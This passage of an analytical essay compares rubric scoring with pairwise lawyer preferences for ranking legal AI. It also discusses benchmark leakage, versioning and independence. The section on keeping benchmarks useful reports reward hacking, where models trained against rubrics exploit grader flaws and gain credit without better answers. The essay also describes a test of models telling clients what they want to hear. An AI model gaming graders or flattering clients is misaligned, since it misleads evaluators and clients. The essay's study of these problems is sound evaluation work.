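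The gate alone may not separate strong models for long, since the points every lawyer considers essential are often the ones every strong model gets right. The ranking would then depend mostly on the partial credit awarded after the gate, which is acceptable if all the memos being ranked are usable. Choosing the essential criteria is harder. Cautious lawyers may mark nearly everything, and if they marked 50 of Crestview's 57 criteria, the gate would be almost the same as the all-pass rule. Two lawyers could mark the list separately, and the gate could include only the criteria they both chose. For each one, they should be able to say what would go wrong for the client if the memo left it out.

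## Scoring against a rubric or comparing two answers

A partner who reads two memos on Crestview can usually say which is better without writing any criteria. Comparative judgement relies on this ability. Experts choose the better of two answers to the same task, and a statistical model combines many such choices into a ranking.

### From choices to a ranking

The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, θ. The probability that a lawyer prefers competitor i to competitor j is

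P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Suppose lawyers prefer model A to model B twice as often as the reverse, and B to C twice as often as the reverse. The statistical model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that lawyers would prefer A to C by 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. With more comparisons, software estimates the strengths that best fit all of them.

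Harvey runs a monthly competition of this kind, called BigLaw Bench: Arena. Lawyers compare answers from five to ten systems, may declare a tie, and explain each choice. Five lawyers comparing five systems on 100 tasks already cast 5,000 votes. Harvey reports the results as Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In a run from September 2025, model D scored 1500, C 1469, A 1467 and B 1294. The formula turns these scores back into predictions:

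| Pair | Lawyers' actual preference | Prediction from the Elo scores |
|---|---|---|
| D over C | 57.4% | 54.5% |
| D over A | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| D over B | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| C over A | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| C over B | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| A over B | 79.3% | 73.0% |

Lawyers clearly preferred C to A, yet the two have almost the same score, because A did better than C against the other two models. A single number per model can't represent this, so anyone choosing between two models needs their direct comparison as well as the ranking. Harvey concludes only that B is the weakest, A and C are too close to call, and D has a slight lead. It would take about 485 independent votes for a preference of 54.5% to be statistically significant.

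Elo scores also don't show how much better the preferred answer was. A model that wins 70% of comparisons by a small margin gets the same score as one that wins 70% by a large margin. Harvey's *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* gives a rough guide based on experience with customers. They usually find a model clearly better in daily work when it leads by 150 to 200 points, or is preferred about 70% of the time, and are mostly neutral about smaller gaps. By that standard, customers would see little difference between A, C and D.

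### A direct test of the two methods

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had lawyers use both methods on the same work. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, with Harvey's rubrics, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. The prompt set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

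The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Snorkel AI and Harvey both supported the study. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level, and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

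| | Comparing pairs | Scoring against the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the answer from the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would give an average rank correlation of 0 and a win rate of 50%. Comparison did better on both measures, but its lead looks very large in rank correlation and moderate in win rate.

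The two measures differ because the win rate counts individual judgements, while the rank correlation first combines about 17 judgements for each pair of levels on a task, so individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If 17 lawyers each choose the better answer 66.9% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only 64% of the time, so pooling widens the gap from 13 points to 29. In a talk on the study, Yang pointed out that even lawyers who were right just 51% of the time would produce a rank correlation of 1 if there were enough of them.

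Averaging scores from more graders makes the result more precise, but if the rubric rewards the wrong things, the average may still rank the models in the wrong order. Comparisons can go wrong in the same way if the lawyers judging them share a bias.

A benchmark with 17 lawyers judging each pair can rely on the pooled result. A firm that asks one partner to choose between two memos should expect a result closer to the win rate, with the partner disagreeing with the intended order about one time in three. Not all of those choices are mistakes. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the levels close together, and when GPT-5.4 compared "excellent" answers with "good" ones, it preferred the "excellent" answer only 69 times out of 100. With 50 versions at each level, some of the "good" answers were probably better than some of the "excellent" ones.

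The lawyers also varied in their choices. When lawyers judged the same task and the same two levels, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Two lawyers agreed with each other 55.3% of the time, about as often as two people would if each independently picked the intended answer two times out of three. But the lawyers had mostly read different versions of the answers, so these figures don't show how often lawyers disagree about the same two texts.

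### Why the rubric scores hardly separated the levels

Most of the criteria did not separate better answers from worse ones. Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers from different levels earned on the same criterion, and about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the better one earned more points in only 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The lawyers' total scores were spread across the whole range, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy.

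When an LLM applied the rubrics, deductions erased the lead of the answers that were meant to be better. GPT-5.4 gave "excellent" answers an average of 10.3 positive points and "intermediate" answers 9.4, but it deducted 3.0 points from the "excellent" answers and 1.9 from the "intermediate" ones, which left the "excellent" answers slightly behind. Without deductions, it would have ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Deductions had little effect on the lawyers' scores, where removing them raised the same figure from 57% to 63%. If GPT-5.4's deductions were justified, however, the "excellent" answers contained more errors, and the intended order was partly wrong.

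All eight LLM judges in the study also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by applying the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the answer from the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did, but its rubric scores favoured that answer in only 46.5%. It may have processed the answers more carefully than a busy lawyer would. It may also have recognised traces of the prompt that have little to do with legal quality, such as phrases that a model tends to use when told to be nuanced.

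### How much of the advantage was length

The answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new, longer one from the same model with the same quality settings, then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The lawyers preferred the "excellent" answer in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% originally.

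A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that doesn't, Q. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two results gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over guessing. The estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%.

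The lawyers weren't necessarily biased towards long answers. A model that has to write more usually adds points, and some of them may be useful, so a weaker answer with twice as much analysis could really be the better memo. Still, the result considerably weakens the case for comparison. With the lengths balanced, lawyers would choose the "excellent" answer an estimated 57% of the time. That is not much better than the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the rubric figure isn't adjusted for any benefit longer answers got from the rubrics.

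The speed of the comparisons is also a reason for caution. Each lawyer saw the same three answers across all three pairs, which saved reading time. But the median comparison took less than two minutes, and in half the pairs one answer was at least about 600 words longer than the other, so many lawyers must have skimmed.

### Tacit judgement or badly matched rubrics?

Yang and colleagues give two reasons to favour comparison. Choosing between two answers may be easier than scoring one. Experienced lawyers may also recognise qualities they would struggle to list in advance, such as persuasive force or good strategy. For example, two memos could both pass every criterion on the Pinnacle licence, yet only one might make clear to a director how to vote.

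The win rate was 19 points higher for comparison than for rubrics among lawyers with four to seven years of practice, but only 5 points higher among those with 20 years or more. If the second explanation were right, we would expect the opposite, because the most experienced lawyers have the most unwritten knowledge to draw on. The senior group was small, so the true difference between the groups could be smaller, but nothing here suggests that comparison draws out senior lawyers' unwritten knowledge.

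The rubrics may have been a poor match for the qualities that the prompt varied. BigLaw Bench dates from 2024, before anyone could know how a 2026 model would respond to an instruction to be more nuanced. Yang and colleagues examined 84 items from five of the rubrics. Four fifths of the items concerned one of the six qualities, but mostly completeness, so an answer that handled an ambiguity better or took a firmer position would often have earned nothing extra. The rubrics were also short, with a median of 12 criteria and a minimum of two, whereas the tasks in Harvey's newer benchmark average about 60 criteria.

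When an audience member at Yang's talk asked whether the rubrics just weren't good enough, Yang replied that experts at Harvey had written them with more care than is typical, but agreed that a full answer would require comparing the best possible rubrics with preferences.

In a study outside law, judging with a rubric matched experts' preferences more often than choosing directly between two answers. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge pairs of feedback on essays, once by choosing directly and once by checking detailed rubric items tied to the essay. The rubric method agreed with the experts' consensus preference on 125 of 136 pairs, and the direct choice agreed on 107. The same model judged both times, so the rubric items probably made the difference. Feedback on an essay is much simpler than a deal memo, but the result shows that criteria don't necessarily lose what experts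 value.

JudgmentBench therefore shows that 30 particular rubrics were poor at ranking answers that differed mainly in depth, coverage and style. It didn't test the case in which rubrics should do best, where a well-written memo gives the wrong deadline, because the prompts never told the model to plant factual errors. A lawyer who skims two polished memos is unlikely to find such an error.

### When lawyers prefer different answers

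JudgmentBench assumes that there is one correct order. Guha argues in *LegalBench2* that experts can often reasonably disagree about which legal answer is better. The benchmark collects preferences from several attorneys on tasks from transactional work, litigation, legal aid and other fields, and can use them to produce a separate leaderboard for each attorney. A litigator who likes short, aggressive briefs may rank the models differently from a colleague who wants every counterargument covered, and an average of the two would suit neither. The drawback is that each attorney would have to make several hundred choices before a personal leaderboard could separate two close models.

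The benchmark also tests whether LLM judges choose the answer an expert would prefer. The project's website, LegalBench V2, illustrates this with two summaries of a court opinion on personal jurisdiction, written for a litigator. The weaker summary puts the holding after two paragraphs of procedural history, omits the limits the court placed on its reasoning and uses unexplained Latin. The better one opens with the holding, identifies the two decisive facts, explains the ruling's scope and uses plain English.

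A lawyer could write a criterion for every one of those differences, so this example doesn't require comparison. Comparison is easier to justify for other tasks on the website, such as choosing between two strategies for questioning a witness. One strategy might pin the witness down early, while the other lets the witness talk and brings out a contradiction at the end. A rubric would have to favour one approach or give both full marks.

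### When the answer is better than the expert's

Unlike a rubric, whose authors set a maximum score, a comparison of two answers has no upper limit, so judges can still rank answers that are better than anything they would have written themselves.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors of contract law from 14 US law schools supplied questions that students might ask after class. For 40 of these questions, the researchers collected short answers from the professors and from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which can look things up in the course's casebook. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors then picked which of two answers they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and even the most sceptical professor did so 56% of the time.

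Length probably explains less here than in JudgmentBench. The researchers told the systems to keep to the typical length of a professor's answer, and differences in length, structure and other surface features accounted for only part of the AI's advantage. The instructions also asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on an answer and to do no research, so the study shows that the AI gave better quick answers, not that it knows more contract law. Still, if each professor had turned a quick answer into a rubric, the AI could at best have scored full marks, and the scores wouldn't have shown that other professors preferred its answer.

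Thomson Reuters makes a similar argument for its own benchmark, CoCoBench. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, each with a model answer that other attorneys have reviewed. Alexander objects that a binary criterion can reward an answer for merely mentioning the right law. That is a fair objection to loosely written criteria, but it is much weaker against precise ones, such as a criterion that requires the exact total exposure in the Crestview memo.

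When attorneys judged CoCounsel's answers against these model answers, they were also comparing two answers, one of which was always the expert's. The result gives readers an idea of how good CoCounsel's answers are in absolute terms, which a ranking of AI systems alone can't do. But Thomson Reuters published no results for rival products on these tasks, so readers can't tell which product is better.

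Alexander also describes an error that overall impressions can miss. A memo can state the law correctly but cite a real case that doesn't support the statement, and a lawyer finds the error only by opening the case. CoCoBench checks the link between each claim and its source separately, so Thomson Reuters doesn't rely on attorneys' overall judgement alone either.

### What each method can show about two strong models

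Comparison works best when graders compare the two strong models directly. In the professors' study, Gemini beat the professors in 75.9% of comparisons and NotebookLM beat them in 74.7%, which looks like a tie. But when the professors compared the two systems with each other, they chose Gemini about 60% of the time. An opponent that both models usually beat separates them poorly, for much the same reason that an easy criterion does.

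A direct comparison can also use tasks on which both models get the same pass-or-fail score. On *Legal Research Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either both passed or both failed 322 of 413 questions (78%). Pass-or-fail scores on those questions can't show which model is better, but a lawyer could still prefer one of the two answers. If both were equally good, though, a forced choice would add only noise.

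With enough votes, comparison can separate the best models. *DSArena* (2026) ranked models on data science reports using 2,038 human votes. Claude Opus 5 came first by 133 points (95% confidence interval 73 to 196), which means people would prefer its report to the runner-up's about 68% of the time. This lead is much clearer than any among the top models on the legal leaderboards, but data scientists may be judging qualities, such as good charts, that matter less in a legal memo.

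Comparing answers doesn't always find a winner. In late 2025, Harvey had lawyers compare four AI systems that answer questions about US company filings, and the systems got practically equal scores, between 1488 and 1500. Answers by human lawyers, which Harvey had also included, scored 1651, so the AI systems had plateaued well below what was possible. Harvey later rebuilt its own system, and the rebuilt system scored 1695 to the human answers' 1689. Harvey was testing its own product, but other evaluators could also include a few expert answers to see whether tied models match good human work or are equally far below it.

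A developer learns more from a rubric than from a comparison. A preference of 60% doesn't show whether the losing memo missed a contract or was awkwardly structured, or whether the winning memo was fit to send. With a rubric, a lawyer can check each verdict against the text and dispute it. Nagl judges that comparison fails to provide reasons, useful feedback or control for the examiner, and argues that rubrics should remain the default for legal assessment that others need to check. That seems decisive for an exam, since a candidate is entitled to reasons. A law firm choosing between two products can more easily accept an unexplained preference from its own lawyers, but it would still want to know about any false statements.

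The best evidence on strong models also favours rubrics for catching missing facts and wrong amounts, which make up many of the failures on Harvey's newer benchmark. The rubric already contains the right figures, whereas a lawyer comparing two forty-page memos would have to look up every figure in both.

### Combining them

The person or model comparing two answers can be shown the rubric. In *PReMISE* (2026), an LLM judge receives the whole list of criteria, decides which matter for the two answers and gives a single verdict. The judge can then weigh a missed deadline against a missing heading without fixed weights. But nobody can check how it weighed them, so the method loses much of a rubric's usefulness.

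*LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses the rubric to choose which pairs to compare. An LLM or a program first scores the answers. A pair qualifies if the higher-scoring answer leads by at least 10% and ranks in the top half, and a person then confirms the preference. This method should produce reliable examples for testing LLM judges, but it ranks the strongest models poorly because it discards close pairs, including those in which a lawyer would see a clear difference that the rubric doesn't capture.

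For ranking strong models, it makes more sense to have lawyers compare the answers that the rubric can't separate. The rubric and a check for false statements first remove the memos that nobody should send. Lawyers then compare the remaining memos without knowing which model wrote them. Salinas and colleagues used a simpler version of this, letting professors flag any answer as harmful to students, regardless of which answer they preferred. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the answers written by their colleagues.

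The cost is manageable. Suppose two models both produce a usable memo on 80 of 120 tasks, and three lawyers each spend 20 minutes comparing each pair. That takes 80 hours, or $10,000 at the $125 an hour that Yang and colleagues assume for Snorkel AI's lawyers. If the majority's choice decides each task, one model would have to win at least 50 of the 80 for the result to be statistically significant. A comparison of this size would detect a clear preference but could easily miss a slight one, and adding tasks would help more than adding lawyers. The evaluators should also report how often the longer memo won.

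The comparisons can then improve the rubric. When most lawyers prefer the memo with the lower rubric score, someone should read their reasons. Harvey already sorts the explanations from its Arena into four groups, called alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence, and Yang and colleagues plan to derive whole rubrics from lawyers' preferences. If the lawyers preferred a Crestview memo because it told the board which consent to seek first, the rubric's author can add a criterion for that, but if the only reason was its length, the rubric was probably right. Any new criterion should be tested on memos that weren't used to write it, because almost any list of criteria can be made to fit choices its author has already seen.

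## Keeping a benchmark useful after release

Harvey encourages developers to use a public benchmark both to measure models and to improve them. Grupen and colleagues suggest using the Legal Agent Benchmark's criteria as "per-criterion reward signals" in training, and they want future datasets to support training as well as evaluation. Scores will rise as developers do this, so a law firm will have to check whether the models' memos have improved as much as their scores.

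### How public tasks lose their value

The simplest problem is leakage. A model trained on the Crestview files and rubric may recall the total exposure instead of calculating it. This can happen by accident, because developers train on text collected from the web. In their article on who builds legal benchmarks, Guha and colleagues conclude that an organisation can't reuse a benchmark it has released and has to pay for a new one each time. Keeping tasks private, as Harvey does with 120 of them, is a cheaper way to protect against leakage, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that privacy delays saturation.

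Keeping a benchmark's tasks private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones, which can raise scores without any leak. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training assignments with the same structure as those in the benchmark. According to Fireworks AI, which worked with Harvey on the training, Tenet passed 19.7% of the private tasks, or about 24, while its base model, Kimi K3, passed 10.8%, or about 13.

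Using the criteria as rewards creates a further risk. Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the model's score, which may be better legal analysis but may also be exploiting the judge's mistakes or faults that the rubric doesn't penalise. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) warns that a strong model "will learn to exploit any flaw in the grader".

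### Better legal work or better rubric-meeting?

Some of what models learn from legal rubrics is clearly useful. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for other businesses, trained the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on part of Harvey's benchmark. On 180 tasks not used in training, the criterion pass rate rose from 85.3% to 91.3% and the all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%. The model began to give exact figures instead of rounding them, which turned 243 failed criteria into passes. It also invented fewer facts about the files, which accounted for another 70, although the training did not explicitly penalize invention. A further 185 criteria changed because the model began to always save a finished document. That matters to a client, but it is a skill in using software and is little evidence of legal ability.

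Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* reports a similar result for a small 9-billion-parameter model. After 40 training steps with the rubric as the only reward, its criterion pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 42.5% to 63.0%. The model had relied on keyword searches, but it learned to read more of the documents, as the strongest models do, and its keyword searches fell by 67%.

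The best evidence that such training can also make answers worse comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against rubrics, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. They then had three stronger models check the criteria on which the trained model had newly earned credit. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, 36% of the total, was that the judge passed a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. This is another reason to check only one point per criterion.

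A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is the rubrics, which gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain. Rubric writers can't list every way an answer might mislead, even when they can list the facts that belong in it.

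Software generated these rubrics, the model was small, and no human experts compared the final answers. Harvey's rubrics could have the same weakness, though, since the examples Grupen and colleagues give mostly check whether a memo contains a fact, a figure or a recommendation. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the model with the highest criterion pass rate also had the most material hallucinations. One would expect training against such rubrics to produce this pattern, but nobody has shown that it did.

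An evaluator can test for the difference by comparing the model before and after training. Lawyers can write new tasks after the training ends, and another team that hasn't seen the original rubrics can write new criteria for the old tasks. Practising lawyers can also choose between memos from the two versions without knowing which is which. The table shows the expected results.

| What the model learned | Old tasks, old criteria | New tasks, same authors | Old tasks, fresh criteria | Lawyers' choice on new tasks |
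|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to particular tasks | Higher score | No change | Slightly higher score | No preference |
| Habits that one team's rubrics reward | Higher score | Higher score | Little change | No preference, or the untrained model |
| Better legal work | Higher score | Higher score | Higher score | The trained model |

Applied Compute and Harvey's project with Baseten tested their models on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but these tests can't show whether the models do better legal work or have learned habits that Harvey's rubrics reward.

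Harvey also tested Tenet on other companies' benchmarks. On Redline Bench, a contract negotiation test by the legal company Crosby, the score rose from 49.3% to 55.5% in Crosby's own harness. On PRBench's Hard subset it rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which Harvey describes as not statistically significant. Tenet therefore seems to have improved at working through files and drafting documents, with little change in legal reasoning on single questions. Harvey's training also slightly favoured shorter documents, which should discourage padding. But Redline Bench uses rubrics too, and Harvey reports no blind comparison by lawyers.

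Changes to the harness can look like gains from training. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet raised Kimi K3's score on Mercor's APEX-Agents from 58.8% to 74.0%, but Harvey's appendix shows that the untrained Kimi K3 reached 67.5% in Harvey's harness. So 8.7 of the 15.2 points came from the harness, and at most 6.5 came from training. In the Baseten project, a harness that had the model take notes and then clear its working memory multiplied the all-pass rate by 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 3.7 for GPT-5.5, without any training. Either kind of improvement benefits a firm that buys the whole product, but comparing models requires running them in the same harness.

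### Which extensions add real difficulty?

New tasks add real difficulty if strong models fail them for reasons that matter to a lawyer. Other new tasks still help against leakage and make scores more precise, although halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

By that standard, adding practice areas probably brings mostly new material. Harvey planned to extend BigLaw Bench in 2026 with workflows from six areas, including capital markets, arbitration and intellectual property. In Vals AI's run of the Legal Agent Benchmark, the top five models had similar scores in every area, so another area of the same kind is unlikely to separate them. The research extension is harder because Harvey deliberately chose problems that models were failing.

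Harvey has also found an easy way to reuse old tasks. It took a question about whether certain actions would trigger a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles an investor to terms given to other investors. It asked the question neutrally, then as a fund manager hoping for a loophole, and then as the investor hoping for the benefit. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that changes its prediction is telling clients what they want to hear. The new versions test for this without a new rubric, and a model that has memorised the neutral version may still fail them.

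Contract negotiation requires different skills. Pinkston (2026), in *Harvey Expands Legal Agent Benchmark to Contract Negotiation*, describes a task in which the other side has marked up a services agreement. The model must decide whether to accept, negotiate or escalate each change, then produce a revised draft and a list of open issues. The extension has 500 tasks and seems to be at least as hard as the original benchmark. Tenet had the best score Harvey reported, 11.3%, and Kimi K3 had 9.3%, a difference of only one task on the 50-task private set. Pinkston reports that Harvey also plans tests in which the other side responds. These would show whether an early concession weakens the client's position later, which a single round can't show.

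Larger files make the work much harder. In Harvey's diligence tasks, a model may have to find the risks in up to 80 million tokens of documents, far more than it can read at once. No standard set-up that Harvey tested met more than 43.8% of the criteria. A harness that lets one model delegate reading to others reached 46.1%, and training the model to delegate more raised this to 60.1%. These tasks leave plenty of room to separate systems, but they partly measure how well the software divides up the reading.

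Adding jurisdictions to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it harder. Harvey more than doubled BigLaw Bench's public dataset by adding tasks that adapt core legal work to local rules in the UK, Australia and Spain. A model that can review an English lease may need only the relevant Australian statute to review an Australian one. The tasks become harder when local law differs from what the model has learned and the model fails to detect the difference.

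*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents SG-LegalClarify, which combines this problem with missing facts. Scale AI built the benchmark with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions, 760 of which leave out facts needed for the answer. For example, a user might ask about the penalty for speeding without giving the type of vehicle, the speed or their existing demerit points. The model can ask a simulated user for the missing facts. Each incomplete question also has a complete version, which shows whether a model asks questions even when it doesn't need to.

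Without web search, the 19 models asked nothing in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones. The best model met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria, and the average was 53.8%. With web search, the best score rose to 77.8% and the average to 63.0%, so some of the difficulty was finding the law.

Noticing missing facts matters because a lawyer who doesn't ask can give confident and wrong advice, but it is only part of what makes this test hard. When models with web search asked about every missing fact, they still reached the right conclusion in only 55.6% of trials. An evaluator who wants to measure the skill of asking should therefore report it separately from the legal result. *InsufficiencyBench* tests the same skill in US law, with 144 incomplete versions of 58 questions.

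### Versions, linked scores and retirement

Any change to the tasks, rubrics, judges, harness or scoring rule can change the scores, so each combination needs its own version number. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps its dated July results for Harvey's benchmark online and warns that they are not directly comparable with scores from version 1.1.

The safest way to compare scores across two versions of a benchmark is to rerun the old models on the new one. This is affordable for a benchmark of 120 tasks. The most expensive model that Artificial Analysis had run by July cost about $18.90 per task, or roughly $2,270 for all 120. When a developer has withdrawn an old model, the evaluator can estimate its score on the new version from the tasks that both versions share.

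Suppose half the tasks in a new version of a benchmark come from the old version. An old model, A, scored 70% on the shared tasks. A new model, B, scores 80% on them and 40% on the new tasks, which makes 60% overall. B's odds of passing a shared task are 4 to 1 and A's are 2.33 to 1, so B's odds are 1.71 times as high. If the same ratio holds on the new tasks, where B's odds are 0.67 to 1, A's odds there would be 0.39 to 1. A would then pass 28% of the new tasks and 49% of the whole version, 11 points behind B.

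This works only if the shared tasks haven't leaked. If B saw them in training and would otherwise have scored 70% on them, the two models are equally good and the whole 11-point lead is false. The shared tasks should come from the private set. There also have to be enough of them, because with 40 shared tasks each model's score has a standard error of 6 or 7 points.

The owner should set the rules for retirement before release, because a company whose product leads an old test has a reason to keep that test in use. A sensible rule would be to stop ranking models when paired tests can't separate the top five in two successive rounds and lawyers find that most of the remaining failures are mistakes in the rubric or the grading. If the models are tied well below the ceiling, the owner should first try adding tasks or using a less noisy scoring rule. A retired benchmark can still serve as a minimum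 test for cheaper models, and the owner can publish its private tasks so that outsiders can check the old rankings.

Some benchmarks fall out of use without any such decision. In its report on Tenet, Harvey called PRBench's public leaderboard stale because the newest model on it was GPT-5. Guha and colleagues write that academics also neglect upkeep because journals and conferences reward new benchmarks, while running the latest models on an old one adds little to a researcher's record.

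### Who should build the tests?

Companies that sell legal AI have written many of the tests for it. Guha and colleagues argue that these companies can bias a benchmark without falsifying anything, by choosing tasks their product does well, picking a favourable way of running it, reporting averages that hide weak areas, or testing many versions and publishing the best. This is hard to check from outside. For example, an academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of its questions, but the company said its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10%. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but outsiders couldn't compare them because the company hadn't published its own.

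The companies argue that they have the lawyers and know the work. Harvey's lawyers based the benchmark's tasks on real client matters, and Alexander, writing for Thomson Reuters, argues that a high score means little if the tasks don't resemble legal practice. This is a strong argument for having companies write the tasks, because academics rarely see confidential files and many can't get access to the products. But Guha and colleagues point out that confidentiality can also prevent a vendor from seeing how clients use its software, so the vendor's tasks may reflect its own idea of the clients' work.

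The argument is much weaker when used to justify a company grading its own product. Harvey wrote the benchmark, trained Tenet on tasks of the same kind, ran Tenet on the private set and announced that Tenet had come second. It took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI, whose set-up was slightly different. None of this suggests cheating, and Harvey disclosed these choices along with some unflattering results. For another test, Mercor's APEX, Harvey gave Mercor access to Tenet, and Mercor ran the test without showing Harvey the tasks. That arrangement is better, although Mercor had also helped Harvey build its training data.

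The alternatives also have problems. Law firms know which tasks matter, but a firm that finds the best tool gains by keeping the result from competitors. Universities are more independent, but publication rules usually require them to release their data, and models can then be trained on the tasks. Public bodies have a mandate to test the whole market but often lack the technical staff to do it. Independence is also a matter of degree in such a small field. For example, Guha has consulted for Snorkel AI, now one of Harvey's partners, and Grupen and colleagues thank him for comments on their announcement.

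Guha and colleagues recommend different institutions depending on the budget. With a large budget, they would set up something like the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which since 1994 has tested systems submitted by vendors on private data. Testing legal AI this way would cost more, because the right answer about an eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year. With less money, a consortium could divide the work. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the procedure, and law firms would supply money and lawyers. The large firms that pay might then steer the consortium towards their own kind of work. With very little money, Guha and colleagues would fund narrow tests of the free chatbots that people use for problems such as housing or child custody, since those users are least able to check the answers.

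A consortium that includes rival vendors seems the most practical option for comparing strong models on commercial work. Harvey, Thomson Reuters and Legora could each contribute tasks and rubrics, and lawyers from outside the three companies would review them. An independent body would keep the final set private, run every system in the same way and replace some tasks each year. It would score each vendor's product only on tasks that the vendor had not written. Writing 40 replacement tasks with 60 criteria each would take about 480 hours at the pace of PLawBench's experts, or $60,000 at $125 an hour, not counting review.
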